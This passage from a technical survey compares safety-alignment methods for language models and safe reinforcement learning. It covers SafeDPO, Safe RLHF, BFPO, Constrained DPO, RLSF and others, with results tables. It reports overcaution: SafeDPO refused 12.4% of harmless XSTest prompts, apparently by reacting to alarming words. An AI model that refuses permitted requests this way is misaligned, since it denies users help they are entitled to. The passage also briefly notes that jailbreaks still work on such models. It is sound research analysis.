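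With equal weights, this constraint lets good answers make up for bad ones even more than the average does. Lowering the cost of the safest half of the answers by 20 units satisfies it at $\kappa = 10$, even if the worst answers get worse, because the formula ignores quantiles where the new policy does worse. According to the paper, a large value doesn't prove an improvement at every quantile, but the opposite gap should vanish towards the end of training. Putting the weight on the worst quantiles should fix the problem, and the results are consistent with this. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 92% for the equal-weight version and 97% for the version that counts only the worst quantiles, though that last version was somewhat less helpful. Three versions that weight the tail more gently reached 96% and were about as helpful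 as Safe RLHF.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of bad cases in supervised fine-tuning, where a model may forget its safety training while it learns something else. They measure how much less likely the new model is to give each of a set of known safe answers, and require that at most 5% of the answers deteriorate by more than a threshold. This share jumps whenever an answer crosses the threshold, so gradient methods can't use it directly. They replace it with the average of a ramp function, which is never smaller than the share. With the settings of their main experiments (threshold 0.1, slope 10), the ramp simplifies to $10\max(\Delta, 0)$, where $\Delta$ is the deterioration, so there they bound the average of a rectified quantity, much as RePO penalises one.

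Entesari and Fazlyab prove that a substantial share of cases can fail even when the average harm is small and the harm measure is never negative. Markov's inequality still limits that share for such a measure, since at most a fraction $\mu/\tau$ of cases can exceed $\tau$ if the average is $\mu$. Safe RLHF's cost can go far below zero, so its average implies no such limit unless the cost is rectified by replacing negative values with zero.

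Outside language models, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task they report, the average over all episodes was also over budget, so those are ordinary constraint violations. The ninth combination averaged 19 over all episodes and 139 over the worst tenth, and it hardly performed the task.

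They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on navigation among dense hazards, including some aimed at the worst episodes. With all four, the reward collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within budget. On running tasks with a speed limit, however, several methods controlled the worst episodes and kept the reward high. The researchers' explanation is that stricter limits work where the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. If so, chatbots are a fairly favourable case for a limit on every answer, since a refusal or a careful reply is nearly always available, though it is harder to say how helpful those replies would be.

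## SafeDPO: using safety labels to reorder preference pairs

Dai and colleagues relaxed their limit on every response to a limit on the average. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the strict limit and shows that the optimisation problem then has a simple solution, which a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO) can target. The method uses no reward model, cost model or multiplier, and never samples from the language model during training. It needs helpfulness preferences and a binary safety label for each response, but not the harm rankings that Safe RLHF also collects.

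### From an infinite penalty to a rule for the data

Suppose we subtract a fixed penalty $K$ from the reward of every unsafe response and otherwise keep the usual objective, including its charge for leaving the reference policy. The closed form for that objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so an unsafe response now loses a further factor of $\exp(K/\beta)$. Kim and colleagues prove that as $K$ grows, the best policy converges to the best policy under the strict limit. They also work out how large a penalty is enough. To hold the total probability of unsafe responses to at most $\epsilon$, it suffices that

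$$K \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon},$$

where rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the reference policy gives a safe response with probability at least $\delta$ on every prompt. In the toy driving case, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 2$, a penalty of 16.8 is enough to keep A below 1%. (The bound is a bit loose, since 13.0 would do.)

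In the limit, an unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity and the exponential turns that into a zero:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe},\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

For the driver, B has a weight of $e^{3} \approx 20.1$ and C a weight of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so the policy never chooses A and chooses B about 92% of the time and C about 8%. The expected reward is 5.62 and the expected cost is 0.92. With the same reference policy and $\beta$, the limit on average cost allowed a reward of 6.97, but the policy chose A on 37% of trips.

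This solution doesn't depend on how harmful A is. A cost of 2.1, 4 or 40 gives the same policy, because all three are labeled "unsafe" and the strict limit applies to them equally. A yes-or-no label leaves out severity, which matters a great deal for a limit on the average cost but not for the strict limit, so the method doesn't need a cost model.

The formula still contains the unknown reward. DPO gets round this by fitting the policy to preferences, so the remaining question is which preferences an evaluator would express if unsafe responses really were worth minus infinity. Between two safe responses, nothing changes. Between a safe and an unsafe response, the gap is infinite and the safe one wins with probability one, whatever the human evaluator thought of their helpfulness. Between two unsafe responses, the Bradley–Terry model has no answer, since minus infinity less minus infinity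 is undefined. Kim and colleagues leave these pairs out, on the ground that the best policy never gives either response. The result is a rule for editing the dataset:

| Preferred response | Other response | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| safe | safe | keep |
| safe | unsafe | keep |
| unsafe | safe | swap |
| unsafe | unsafe | drop |

SafeDPO then runs ordinary DPO on the edited pairs. In the toy case, the evaluator almost always prefers A to B and A to C, and SafeDPO uses the labels to swap all of those pairs. B still beats C in 99.3% of their comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 5. This makes B about 12 times as likely as C, matching the ratio of 92% to 8% in the closed form.

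### The safety margin

Kim and colleagues add one more setting, a margin $\Delta \ge 0$ that applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Write $m$ for the gap between the winner's implied reward and the loser's. The loss on such a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma( m - \Delta ).$$

The slope of this loss, $\sigma(\Delta - m)$, determines how hard training pushes the two responses apart. Without a margin, the slope starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 when the gap $m$ reaches 5. With $\Delta = 10$, it starts close to 1 and is still 0.99 at a gap of 5. Training with the margin therefore keeps pushing the responses apart strongly until the gap is about as large as $\Delta$.

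*SafeDPO* argues that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged because the unsafe response already has zero probability there and the gap is infinite, so subtracting 10 from it makes no difference. Pairs of safe responses have no margin, so their part of the loss is unchanged. *BSO* (2026) calls the margin a heuristic addition that doesn't follow from the optimisation problem. Both descriptions seem right, since the argument for an unchanged optimum relies on an infinite gap, which no training run reaches.

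### An optimum at infinity

On a safe–unsafe pair without a margin, the loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. For the B–C pairs, a finite gap does minimize the loss, because C occasionally wins. A language model gives every response some positive probability, so it can approach the solution but never reach it. How close it gets depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the margin. The penalty strength $\beta$ is meant to control how far the policy moves from the reference, but it sets no stopping point on safe–unsafe pairs.

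This is a general weakness of DPO, which SafeDPO exposes by treating its preferences as certain. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) proves that DPO also drives the gap towards infinity for pairs about facts that the reference model doesn't know. *Suan* (2026) explains that identity preference optimisation (IPO) stops the gap from growing without bound. IPO replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target. Kim and colleagues note that their swap-and-drop rule would also work with such a loss, but leave that to future work. However, a loss with a finite target would no longer exclude unsafe responses, and excluding them is the purpose of the derivation.

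The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair. Training can widen this gap by making the unsafe response much less likely while making the safe one somewhat less likely too. The lost probability then goes to responses that appear in no pair, some of which may be unsafe. This can't happen with three behaviours and every pair in the data, but a real dataset holds only a handful of responses per prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that DPO teaches models to bypass harmful behaviour from pretraining rather than remove it. That may help explain why jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training, still work. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO's loss is poorly suited to learning refusals.

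### Wrong labels and missing safe answers

A wrong label does more damage here than in a cost model because it can reverse a pair. If the BeaverTails annotators' errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, their rate of agreement on safety labels would mean that each was wrong about 10% of the time. With that error rate, B wins only 89% of the A–B pairs that the rule keeps in the toy case. The loss on those pairs then has a finite minimum at a gap of 2.1, where A is no longer excluded and B is 2.9 times as likely as A.

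The outcome depends heavily on $\beta$, however. At 0.1, the value Kim and colleagues use, the same gap would make B more than a billion times as likely as A. A greater practical concern is that a real pair usually appears once, with one set of labels, so any error in them is averaged out only if the model generalises from other pairs. *CompassDPO* (2026) starts from DPO's sensitivity to unreliable comparisons and tries to control it during training.

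Noise also undermines the claim that the margin is neutral. With the same 10% errors and $\Delta = 10$, the best gap on the A–B pairs rises from 2.1 to about 12, and B becomes about 400 times as likely as A, even at $\beta = 2$. In effect, the margin gives the safety labels more weight than their error rate warrants. This is probably good for safety, but it makes the margin a choice about how cautious to be as well as a way to speed up training.

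The proof also needs every prompt to have some safe response, with probability at least $\delta$ under the reference policy. Kim and colleagues call this mild because a refusal is always possible. For chatbots that's fair as far as the theory goes, but the data need a safe response to turn up in the pair. Take a prompt that the reference model answers unsafely 99% of the time. It satisfies the assumption with $\delta = 0.01$, yet both responses are unsafe in 98% of its pairs and the rule drops all of them. The method thus learns least from the prompts on which the model behaves worst, unless someone adds safe answers by hand or the lesson carries over from other prompts. For a controller, even the assumption is doubtful, since a car that is already skidding may have no safe continuation. (Gong and colleagues tested the effect of dropping unsafe pairs in control tasks.)

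### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs, and used the result as their reference policy. They trained SafeDPO from it with $\Delta = 10$ and compared it with three versions of plain DPO. One was trained on the helpfulness preferences, one on the harm rankings, and one on the helpfulness preferences after removing every pair with an unsafe winner. They also trained Safe RLHF, with a smaller batch than the original work used, to fit it in memory.

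The last baseline was SACPO, which Wachi and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *BSO* describes it, SACPO first aligns the model for helpfulness and then realigns the resulting policy for safety. By the closed form, the first step multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the second step uses the resulting policy as its reference and multiplies by $\exp(-\lambda c/\beta)$, the product is the best policy for $r - \lambda c$, the same policy a single step would give. SACPO therefore belongs with the methods that limit the average cost, and it still requires choosing $\lambda$. Kim and colleagues evaluated the released SACPO model and a variant called P-SACPO.

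Each model answered about 800 test prompts. A response counted as safe if a cost model from the Safe RLHF project gave it a cost of at most zero, and GPT-4 judged safety separately. The reward model's helpfulness scores are on a scale where the reference policy is 0 and DPO on helpfulness is 10, while GPT-4 scored helpfulness from 1 to 10.

| Method | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Helpful, by reward model | Helpful, by GPT-4 |
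| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| DPO, helpfulness | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10.00 | 4.32 |
| DPO, safe winners only | 49.8% | 58.7% | 9.08 | 5.43 |
| DPO, harm rankings | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.52 | 6.69 |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.23 | 7.68 |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.80 | 7.59 |
| P-SACPO | 85.5% | 94.1% | 3.88 | 7.69 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 4.61 | 8.14 |

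Both judges rated SafeDPO the safest. According to the cost model, SafeDPO's answer was safe and Safe RLHF's was unsafe on 72 prompts, and the reverse was true on 9. Deleting the pairs with unsafe winners (the row for safe winners only) barely improved on the reference policy. The gain comes from swapping the winner and loser in those pairs, which gives the model direct examples of a harmful answer losing to a safe one.

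The comparison of helpfulness is much less certain. GPT-4 tends to mark harmful answers as unhelpful even when they do what the user asked. It gave a detailed list of scams 1 out of 10. To take safety out of the comparison, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare only pairs of safe answers, and it chose SafeDPO's over Safe RLHF's by 60% to 40% and over SACPO's by 74% to 26%. But under an earlier pair of Safe RLHF's own scoring models, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO 1.3. Kim and colleagues plausibly attribute this gap to Safe RLHF having been trained against nearly the same models. SafeDPO did better on safety under those models, which rated 96% of its answers safe, compared with 91% of Safe RLHF's.

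Five human annotators also rated three models on 100 test questions, with two answers per model to each question. They marked 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, 93.2% of Safe RLHF's and 43% of the reference policy's. They saw no clear difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF in safety, where the gap was about two answers in 200, or in helpfulness, where the scores were 49.9% and 49.7%. The reference policy scored 86.8% on helpfulness because annotators were told to ignore safety when judging it, so an answer to a harmful question could count as helpful.

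The evidence that SafeDPO matches Safe RLHF with far fewer computing resources is stronger than the evidence that it beats Safe RLHF, which relies on automated judges. SafeDPO took 1,388 seconds to train, while Safe RLHF took about 35,200 seconds, or 25 times as long, including training its reward and cost models. SafeDPO also holds two networks in memory, compared with six for Safe RLHF.

### How much the margin contributes

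Kim and colleagues found that SafeDPO's share of safe answers stayed high as they varied the margin from 0 to 20. With no margin, it was comparable to Safe RLHF on safety and helpfulness. At a margin of 50, helpfulness fell. They explain that a very large margin keeps the push on each safe–unsafe pair at full strength, however far apart the responses already are. They say this constant suppression can make a model's text degenerate.

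They also added the margin to the three DPO baselines to test whether it was enough without the reordering. When the preferred response is the unsafe one, the margin term has the opposite sign and weakens the push towards that response. A margin of 10 raised the share of safe answers from 38.6% to 51.6% for DPO trained on helpfulness, and from 50.5% to 62.1% for the version trained only on pairs with a safe winner. For DPO trained on harm rankings, the share rose from 76.8% to 93.9%, and the helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 3.4. In the matching runs, SafeDPO gave 97.2% safe answers and a helpfulness score of 4.9.

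Kim and colleagues call these gains modest and conclude that the reordering is the key factor. The first two baselines support this conclusion. The third is less clear-cut, because a gain of 17 points isn't modest. The harm rankings already put the safe response first in mixed pairs, as the swap does. The remaining differences are that SafeDPO ranks safe answers by helpfulness and drops pairs of unsafe ones. These results probably mean that safety comes mostly from ranking the safe response first, with a large contribution from the margin, and that the rest of the rule mainly protects helpfulness.

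With the same settings, SafeDPO also worked on models of other sizes. The cost model rated 96.4% of answers safe at 1.5 billion parameters, 95.5% at 3 billion, 97.2% at 7 billion, 97.9% at 8 billion and 97.0% at 13 billion. These models come from different families, and Kim and colleagues report no rival methods at the other sizes, so the results give little evidence about whether SafeDPO keeps its advantage there.

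### Refusing harmless questions

PKU-SafeRLHF consists largely of provocative prompts, so a model can do well on it by refusing too often. Kim and colleagues therefore ran XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, and partial refusals of harmless prompts counted as refusals.

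| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, safe winners only | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, harm rankings | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 harmless prompts and gave no unsafe answers, while Safe RLHF refused 8 harmless prompts and gave 31 unsafe answers. Which result is better depends on how much the refusals hurt users and how severe the unsafe answers are, but binary safety labels don't measure severity.

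Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict limit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the closed-form policy excludes only unsafe responses, so a model that had learned it would still give a normal, safe answer about Call of Duty. It seems more likely that the model learns to react to alarming words because it trains on thousands of pairs in which a refusal beats a direct answer, with a margin that keeps widening the gap between them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly argues that the preference pairs used for safety training with DPO often reinforce refusals that are unnatural for the model and insensitive to context. If this explanation is right, adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous to the training pairs might reduce the problem without loosening the limit.

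### Other ways to put labels into a preference loss

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses the two safety labels to set a target for the gap in log-probability ratios (more helpful response minus less helpful). Its loss is the squared difference between the gap and the target. With the paper's settings, the target is $+1$ if only the more helpful response is safe, $+0.5$ if both are safe, $-0.5$ if neither is and $-1$ if only the less helpful one is, all divided by a penalty strength $\tau$. BFPO thus keeps the pairs with two unsafe responses, which SafeDPO drops, and trains the model to prefer the less helpful of the two. Since every target is finite, the loss has a proper minimum but doesn't rule out any response. For the driver with $\tau = 1$, the best fit still plays A 15% of the time. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of helpfulness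 and safety data, a safety classifier rated 95.2% of BFPO's answers to harmful prompts harmless, against 39.7% for DPO, and BFPO lost only a little helpfulness. IPO, which has the squared loss but a fixed target, reached 89.8%. Without the $-0.5$ shift in the targets and without batches balanced between the two kinds of data, BFPO fell to 88.8%, so its lead over IPO may come as much from the balanced batches as from the labels.

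*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) presents Constrained DPO, which keeps the multiplier and the limit on average cost. It scores every response in the dataset once with existing reward and cost models. Each round then relabels the pairs so that the response with the higher $r - \lambda c$ wins, runs DPO on them, estimates the new policy's average cost from 4,000 sampled answers and adjusts $\lambda$. The multiplier settled near 0.4, where the average reward was 4.26 and the average cost was $-0.58$, just within the limit of zero. Beaver-v1, the first-round Safe RLHF model, had a much lower average cost of $-11.64$, but its average reward was only 0.39. The standard deviation of the costs at $\lambda = 0.4$ was 16.7, so a large share of answers must have been unsafe, and one sample printed in the paper gives practical advice on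 smuggling. In theory, the winners should also be drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. At the driver's best weight of 1.59, B should beat A in 68% of comparisons. With the relabelling, B always wins, so the loss again has no finite minimum and training pushes the policy towards B alone instead of the mixture that uses the budget.

Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) object in *Cat-DPO* to applying one safety score uniformly to all pairs, because a model can then look safe on average while staying unsafe on a few kinds of harm. If a model gave unsafe answers to 1% of prompts in 13 equally common categories and 30% in a fourteenth, its overall rate would be about 3%, roughly what the cost model found for SafeDPO. Cat-DPO gives each harm category its own constraint and margin. The margin tightens while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and relaxes once it catches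 up. It therefore works much like a Lagrange multiplier, but acts through the preference loss rather than a cost term. Yang and colleagues report that, on two base models, Cat-DPO had better overall helpfulness and harmlessness than six other preference-learning methods and a smaller gap between its best and worst categories. By the argument for SafeDPO, the choice of margins should not change the optimum, so any benefit from adapting them has to come from the finite training and imperfect labels that the argument leaves out.

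## RLSF: learning step costs from labels on whole trajectories

For a controller such as the car's, an "unsafe" label covers hundreds of decisions, and a learning method has to work out which to change. This is the credit assignment problem. Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the 2024 method of Chirra and colleagues, addresses it by learning a cost for every step from labels on longer stretches of behaviour.

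RLSF takes the reward and the cost budget as given and learns the cost from safety labels rather than preferences. The cost is either 0 or 1 for each state-action pair. An evaluator first watches a whole trajectory. RLSF then cuts the trajectory into segments of equal length, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state anywhere in it. Longer segments need fewer labels, down to one for the whole trajectory.

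### A likelihood that collapses

Let $p_t$ be the model's estimate of the probability that step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so the model gives a "safe" label the probability $\prod_t p_t$. With $y = 1$ for "safe" and $y = 0$ for "unsafe", maximum likelihood means minimising

$$-\,y \sum_t \log p_t \;-\; (1-y)\,\log\Big(1 - \prod_t p_t\Big).$$

Multiplying the step probabilities makes it hard to learn from long unsafe segments. If every step has a safety probability of 0.9, a segment of 10 steps has a safety probability of 0.35, and a segment of 500 steps has one of about $10^{-23}$. The model therefore already gives any long segment a probability of practically 1 of being unsafe, so the gradient from an "unsafe" label is only about $10^{-23}$ per step, which is far too small to show which step was at fault.

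Starting with high probabilities doesn't help either. If the model gives every step a 0.999999 probability of being safe, an "unsafe" label on a 500-step trajectory is very unlikely under the model, and the gradient for each step is about 2,000. When Chirra and colleagues tried to minimise this loss on whole trajectories, the gradients either vanished quickly or exploded.

### Giving each step its segment's label

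RLSF therefore replaces $1 - \prod_t p_t$, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with $\prod_t (1 - p_t)$, the probability that every step is. The logarithm now splits into a sum:

$$-\,y \sum_t \log p_t \;-\; (1-y) \sum_t \log(1 - p_t).$$

This is ordinary binary classification of single steps, where each step takes its segment's label. Training can draw steps at random from the pooled segments, and a segment's length no longer affects the gradient for any one step.

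The surrogate loss is never below the original, because a segment whose steps are all unsafe must contain at least one unsafe step. Chirra and colleagues present this as a guarantee, since a low surrogate loss implies a low original loss. But the two can differ greatly. For an unsafe segment of 10 steps, each with a 0.5 probability of being safe, the original loss is 0.001 and the surrogate is 6.9. The surrogate also deliberately misrepresents how the evaluator labels segments. It treats every step in an unsafe segment as unsafe, so if only one step in 500 was unsafe, it labels the other 499 incorrectly. The hope is that these errors average out, because harmless steps also appear in safe segments and unsafe steps never do.

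Whether they do wash out depends on how often each happens. Write $d_g$ for the frequency with which a state and action occur in safe segments and $d_b$ for the frequency in unsafe ones. The surrogate is smallest at

$$p^* = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b},$$

and RLSF sets the cost to 1 wherever $p^*$ is below one half. Suppose the driver often moves into the fast lane at a legal speed, which is harmless, but tends to do so shortly before a reckless overtake. If this state appears 30 times in safe segments and 50 times in unsafe ones, its safety probability is $30/80 = 0.375$ and RLSF wrongly marks it unsafe.

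### Errors in one direction

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, the learned cost never treats an unsafe state as safe. An unsafe state makes every segment that contains it unsafe, so its $d_g$ and $p^*$ are zero and its learned cost is 1, the correct value. The learned cost therefore equals the true cost plus an added cost for harmless states that appear mostly in unsafe segments. A policy that stays within budget on the learned cost also stays within budget on the true cost.

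This guarantee is useful, but besides clean labels it requires every state and action to appear in the feedback and the classifier to reach the exact optimum. RLSF uses a neural network, which generalises between similar states and may misclassify a rare unsafe one. Random label errors are a smaller threat, since with enough data the majority label still determines each state's cost. An evaluator who usually misses one kind of danger is worse, because those states get mostly "safe" labels and are assigned zero cost.

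The guarantee reduces performance. If a good route passes through the fast-lane state 20 times, RLSF assigns it a cost of 20 even though the route is harmless. With a budget of 10, the policy has to find another route, and with a budget of zero, it has to avoid the state completely.

RLSF mislabels more harmless states as unsafe when segments are longer or the early policy is less safe. Suppose a policy acts unsafely on 1% of its steps, independently of everything else. Only 0.7% of its 500-step runs are safe, so practically every harmless state appears mostly in unsafe runs, and RLSF would mark nearly everything unsafe. Harmless states appear mostly in safe segments only when segments are shorter than about 70 steps. Chirra and colleagues met this problem in their driving simulator, where an untrained policy was so dangerous that long segments would all have been unsafe.

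Overestimates of cost can also perpetuate themselves. If the learned cost of a region is too high, the policy avoids it, so the evaluator provides no labels there to correct the error. Underestimates do get corrected, because the policy visits those regions and the evaluator labels what it does. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this loop, together with forgetting, explains why the policy became too cautious in an ablation that kept only about the last two rounds of feedback.

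One remedy is to raise the budget by a constant to offset the overestimate of the cost. On a task where a simulated car circles between two boundaries, larger constants gave higher returns. But the safety guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the true overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

### Choosing trajectories to label

Labelling every trajectory would take too long, so RLSF selects a trajectory for labelling only if it contains enough new states. A state counts as new if no similar state has appeared in the feedback so far. To compare continuous states, RLSF multiplies each one by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the result. Similar states usually get the same string of signs, and a table records how often each string has occurred.

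The number of queries then falls by itself as the policy settles down. In a comparison averaged over three training runs, this rule used about 1,950 queries and did better than random selection and selection by the classifier's uncertainty, which each used 2,000. The classifier was also less accurate on new trajectories than on familiar ones, which supports querying the new ones. But selecting for novelty doesn't target the overcharge, because the fast-lane state has already appeared 80 times. RLSF will collect more labels on it only when it shares a trajectory with something new.

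After each round of feedback, RLSF refits the classifier, computes costs for the newly collected trajectories, and improves the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with the usual adjustable multiplier. Any other constrained method that learns from fresh trajectories would work.

### Results on 11 benchmark tasks

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated control tasks and compared it with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true costs. They reported the best training run for PPO-Lagrangian but the average of six runs for RLSF, which favors PPO-Lagrangian. RLSF achieved at least about 80% of PPO-Lagrangian's return on 7 of the 11 tasks. The table shows a selection of the tasks. For the first four, which have a budget of zero, the harm columns give the percentage of unsafe steps. For the others, they give the total cost and the budget.

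| Task | One label per | Trajectories labelled | Return, true costs | Return, RLSF | Harm, true costs | Harm, RLSF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point Circle | trajectory | 890 | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.40% | 1.90% |
| Car Circle | trajectory | 1,063 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| HalfCheetah | trajectory | 4,113 | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.42% | 0.06% |
| Walker2d | trajectory | 4,170 | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
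| Point Goal | step | 7,892 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 of 40 | 35.1 of 40 |
| Car Goal | step | 3,867 | 27.4 | 24.3 | 41.7 of 40 | 41.3 of 40 |
| Point Push | step | 6,409 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 of 35 | 30.5 of 35 |

The results with one label per trajectory are impressive given how little information each label holds. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot with a speed limit, about 4,000 yes-or-no answers were enough to recover 94% of the return with fewer unsafe steps. But these tasks probably suit the method well, because their costs depend only on whether the agent's position or speed passes a fixed limit, and a classifier can find such a boundary even when many of its labels are wrong. RLSF also didn't strictly meet the budget of zero. In Point Circle, 1.9% of steps were unsafe, or about 9 in a 500-step run.

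In the Goal and Push tasks, the agent has to avoid small obstacles that it touches only briefly, and Chirra and colleagues used one-step segments. They also used them in the driving simulator, where RLSF had about as few violations as PPO-Lagrangian in three scenarios (a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking into oncoming traffic). With one-step segments, the surrogate and the original loss are identical and there is no credit to assign, so these tasks don't test RLSF's central idea of learning step costs from labels on longer segments. Two of the seven successes are Goal tasks. Labelling every step also takes many labels. Point Goal trajectories last 1,000 steps, so 7,892 of them need almost 8 million.

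A script, rather than human labellers, computed all the feedback from the true cost function. Chirra and colleagues leave testing with noisy human judgement to future work.

One clear advantage of an explicit cost function is that another agent can use it. The researchers learned costs with a simple point-shaped robot, leaving out readings about its own body, then trained a four-legged robot on them without new feedback. On the Circle task, the four-legged robot got a return of 2.00, compared with 2.69 when trained on the true costs, and had fewer violations. On Goal, its return was 1.20, compared with 1.45, and it stayed within budget.

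### What other groups found

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) reran RLSF as a baseline for their own method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. On three running tasks, it reached 79% to 82% of PPO-Lagrangian's return, much like the original results. It did badly on obstacle tasks. On Goal, its return was 5.8, compared with 23.5 for PPO-Lagrangian, and its cost was 8.2 against a budget of 20. On Button, its return was negative and its cost was 4.3 against a budget of 40. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to RLSF overestimating costs when it learns them from segments. This is consistent with the argument above and with the much better Goal results that Chirra and colleagues got from single-step labels, although Chirra and colleagues used a budget twice as large.

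Low and colleagues retested RLSF on eight tasks with a budget of 25. On five of them its average cost was below 6, again a sign of excessive caution. This caution didn't always reduce return. On Walker2d, RLSF had a cost of 0.3 and a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian with true costs. On one car task, though, it went over budget, with an average cost of 33.8 and enormous variation between training runs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the guarantee. Low and colleagues count a partial run as safe while its total cost is within the limit, and if they used the same rule for RLSF, some segments labeled "safe" would have contained unsafe states.

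### Stronger guarantees from labels on single steps

Two earlier lines of theory require more detailed labels than RLSF but provide stronger guarantees. RLSF's guarantee covers only the trained policy. The agent has to drive dangerously during training because the evaluator needs unsafe segments to label. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) describes an algorithm, SABRE, that never takes an unsafe action, even during training.

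SABRE assumes that the true safety rule belongs to a known family of rules, that labels on single actions are always correct, and that one policy is safe from the start (for a cleaning robot, staying still). It keeps every rule in the family that fits the labels so far and takes an action only if it is safe under all of those rules. Suppose safety depends on speed, and the evaluator has approved 40 km/h and rejected 60. Every speed in between is safe under some of the remaining rules and unsafe under others, so the agent won't drive at 50, but between episodes it can ask about driving at 50 in a state it has already visited. SABRE steers towards states where the remaining rules conflict, collects labels there, and optimises the real reward only at the end.

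Bennett and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy's reward is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best safe policy. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least like $1/\epsilon$, while the bound on labels grows only with powers of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so extra precision requires many more episodes but few extra labels. In a small experiment with five-step episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions, got nearly the best possible reward and needed labels for roughly 0.2% of the state–action pairs it met.

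The assumption that some policy is safe in every state is strong. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* that even a racing driver has no safe action left at 100 km/h one metre from a wall. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, requires that all remaining steps of the episode be safe with high probability. As in RLSF's likelihood, the probability that every step is safe is a product of per-step probabilities, so for a 50-step episode to be safe 90% of the time, each step must be safe about 99.8% of the time.

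To look that far ahead, LoBiSaRL assumes that safety follows a logistic-type model with known features that change smoothly. It also assumes a known cautious policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed, under which the state changes little from one step to the next. The algorithm computes a pessimistic estimate of the current action's safety, subtracts the most that safety could deteriorate by the end of the episode, and takes the action only if the result is still high enough. The further the policy strays from the cautious one, the more the algorithm has to subtract.

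Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random grid worlds. It took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. A version that checked only the current step earned 86% but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. The worlds were built to fit the logistic model, so the experiment shows how much reward is lost by looking ahead when the assumptions hold, but it provides little evidence about real driving. RLSF adds the task of working out which step of a long run was at fault, which neither algorithm has to do.

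### Newer ways to divide the blame

Low and colleagues return to the likelihood that RLSF dropped. Their method, TraCeS, also multiplies one factor per step to get the probability that a run is still safe, but the factors come from a recurrent network that carries a summary of the run so far. The same swerve can therefore lower the probability a little early on and a lot when the run is close to its limit. The network works with logarithms, and capping how far one step can lower their sum helps keep training stable. Labels on partial runs, given every 20 steps on the longer tasks, narrow down where the probability should fall.

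The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. To make at least 90% of runs safe, TraCeS keeps the expected total cost of a run below $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$. This constraint is stricter than the 90% target. For example, if the network gives safe runs a safety probability of 1 and unsafe runs 0.01, at most 2.3% of runs can be unsafe, not 10%. TraCeS is therefore also cautious by design, but it doesn't require a known cost function or limit.

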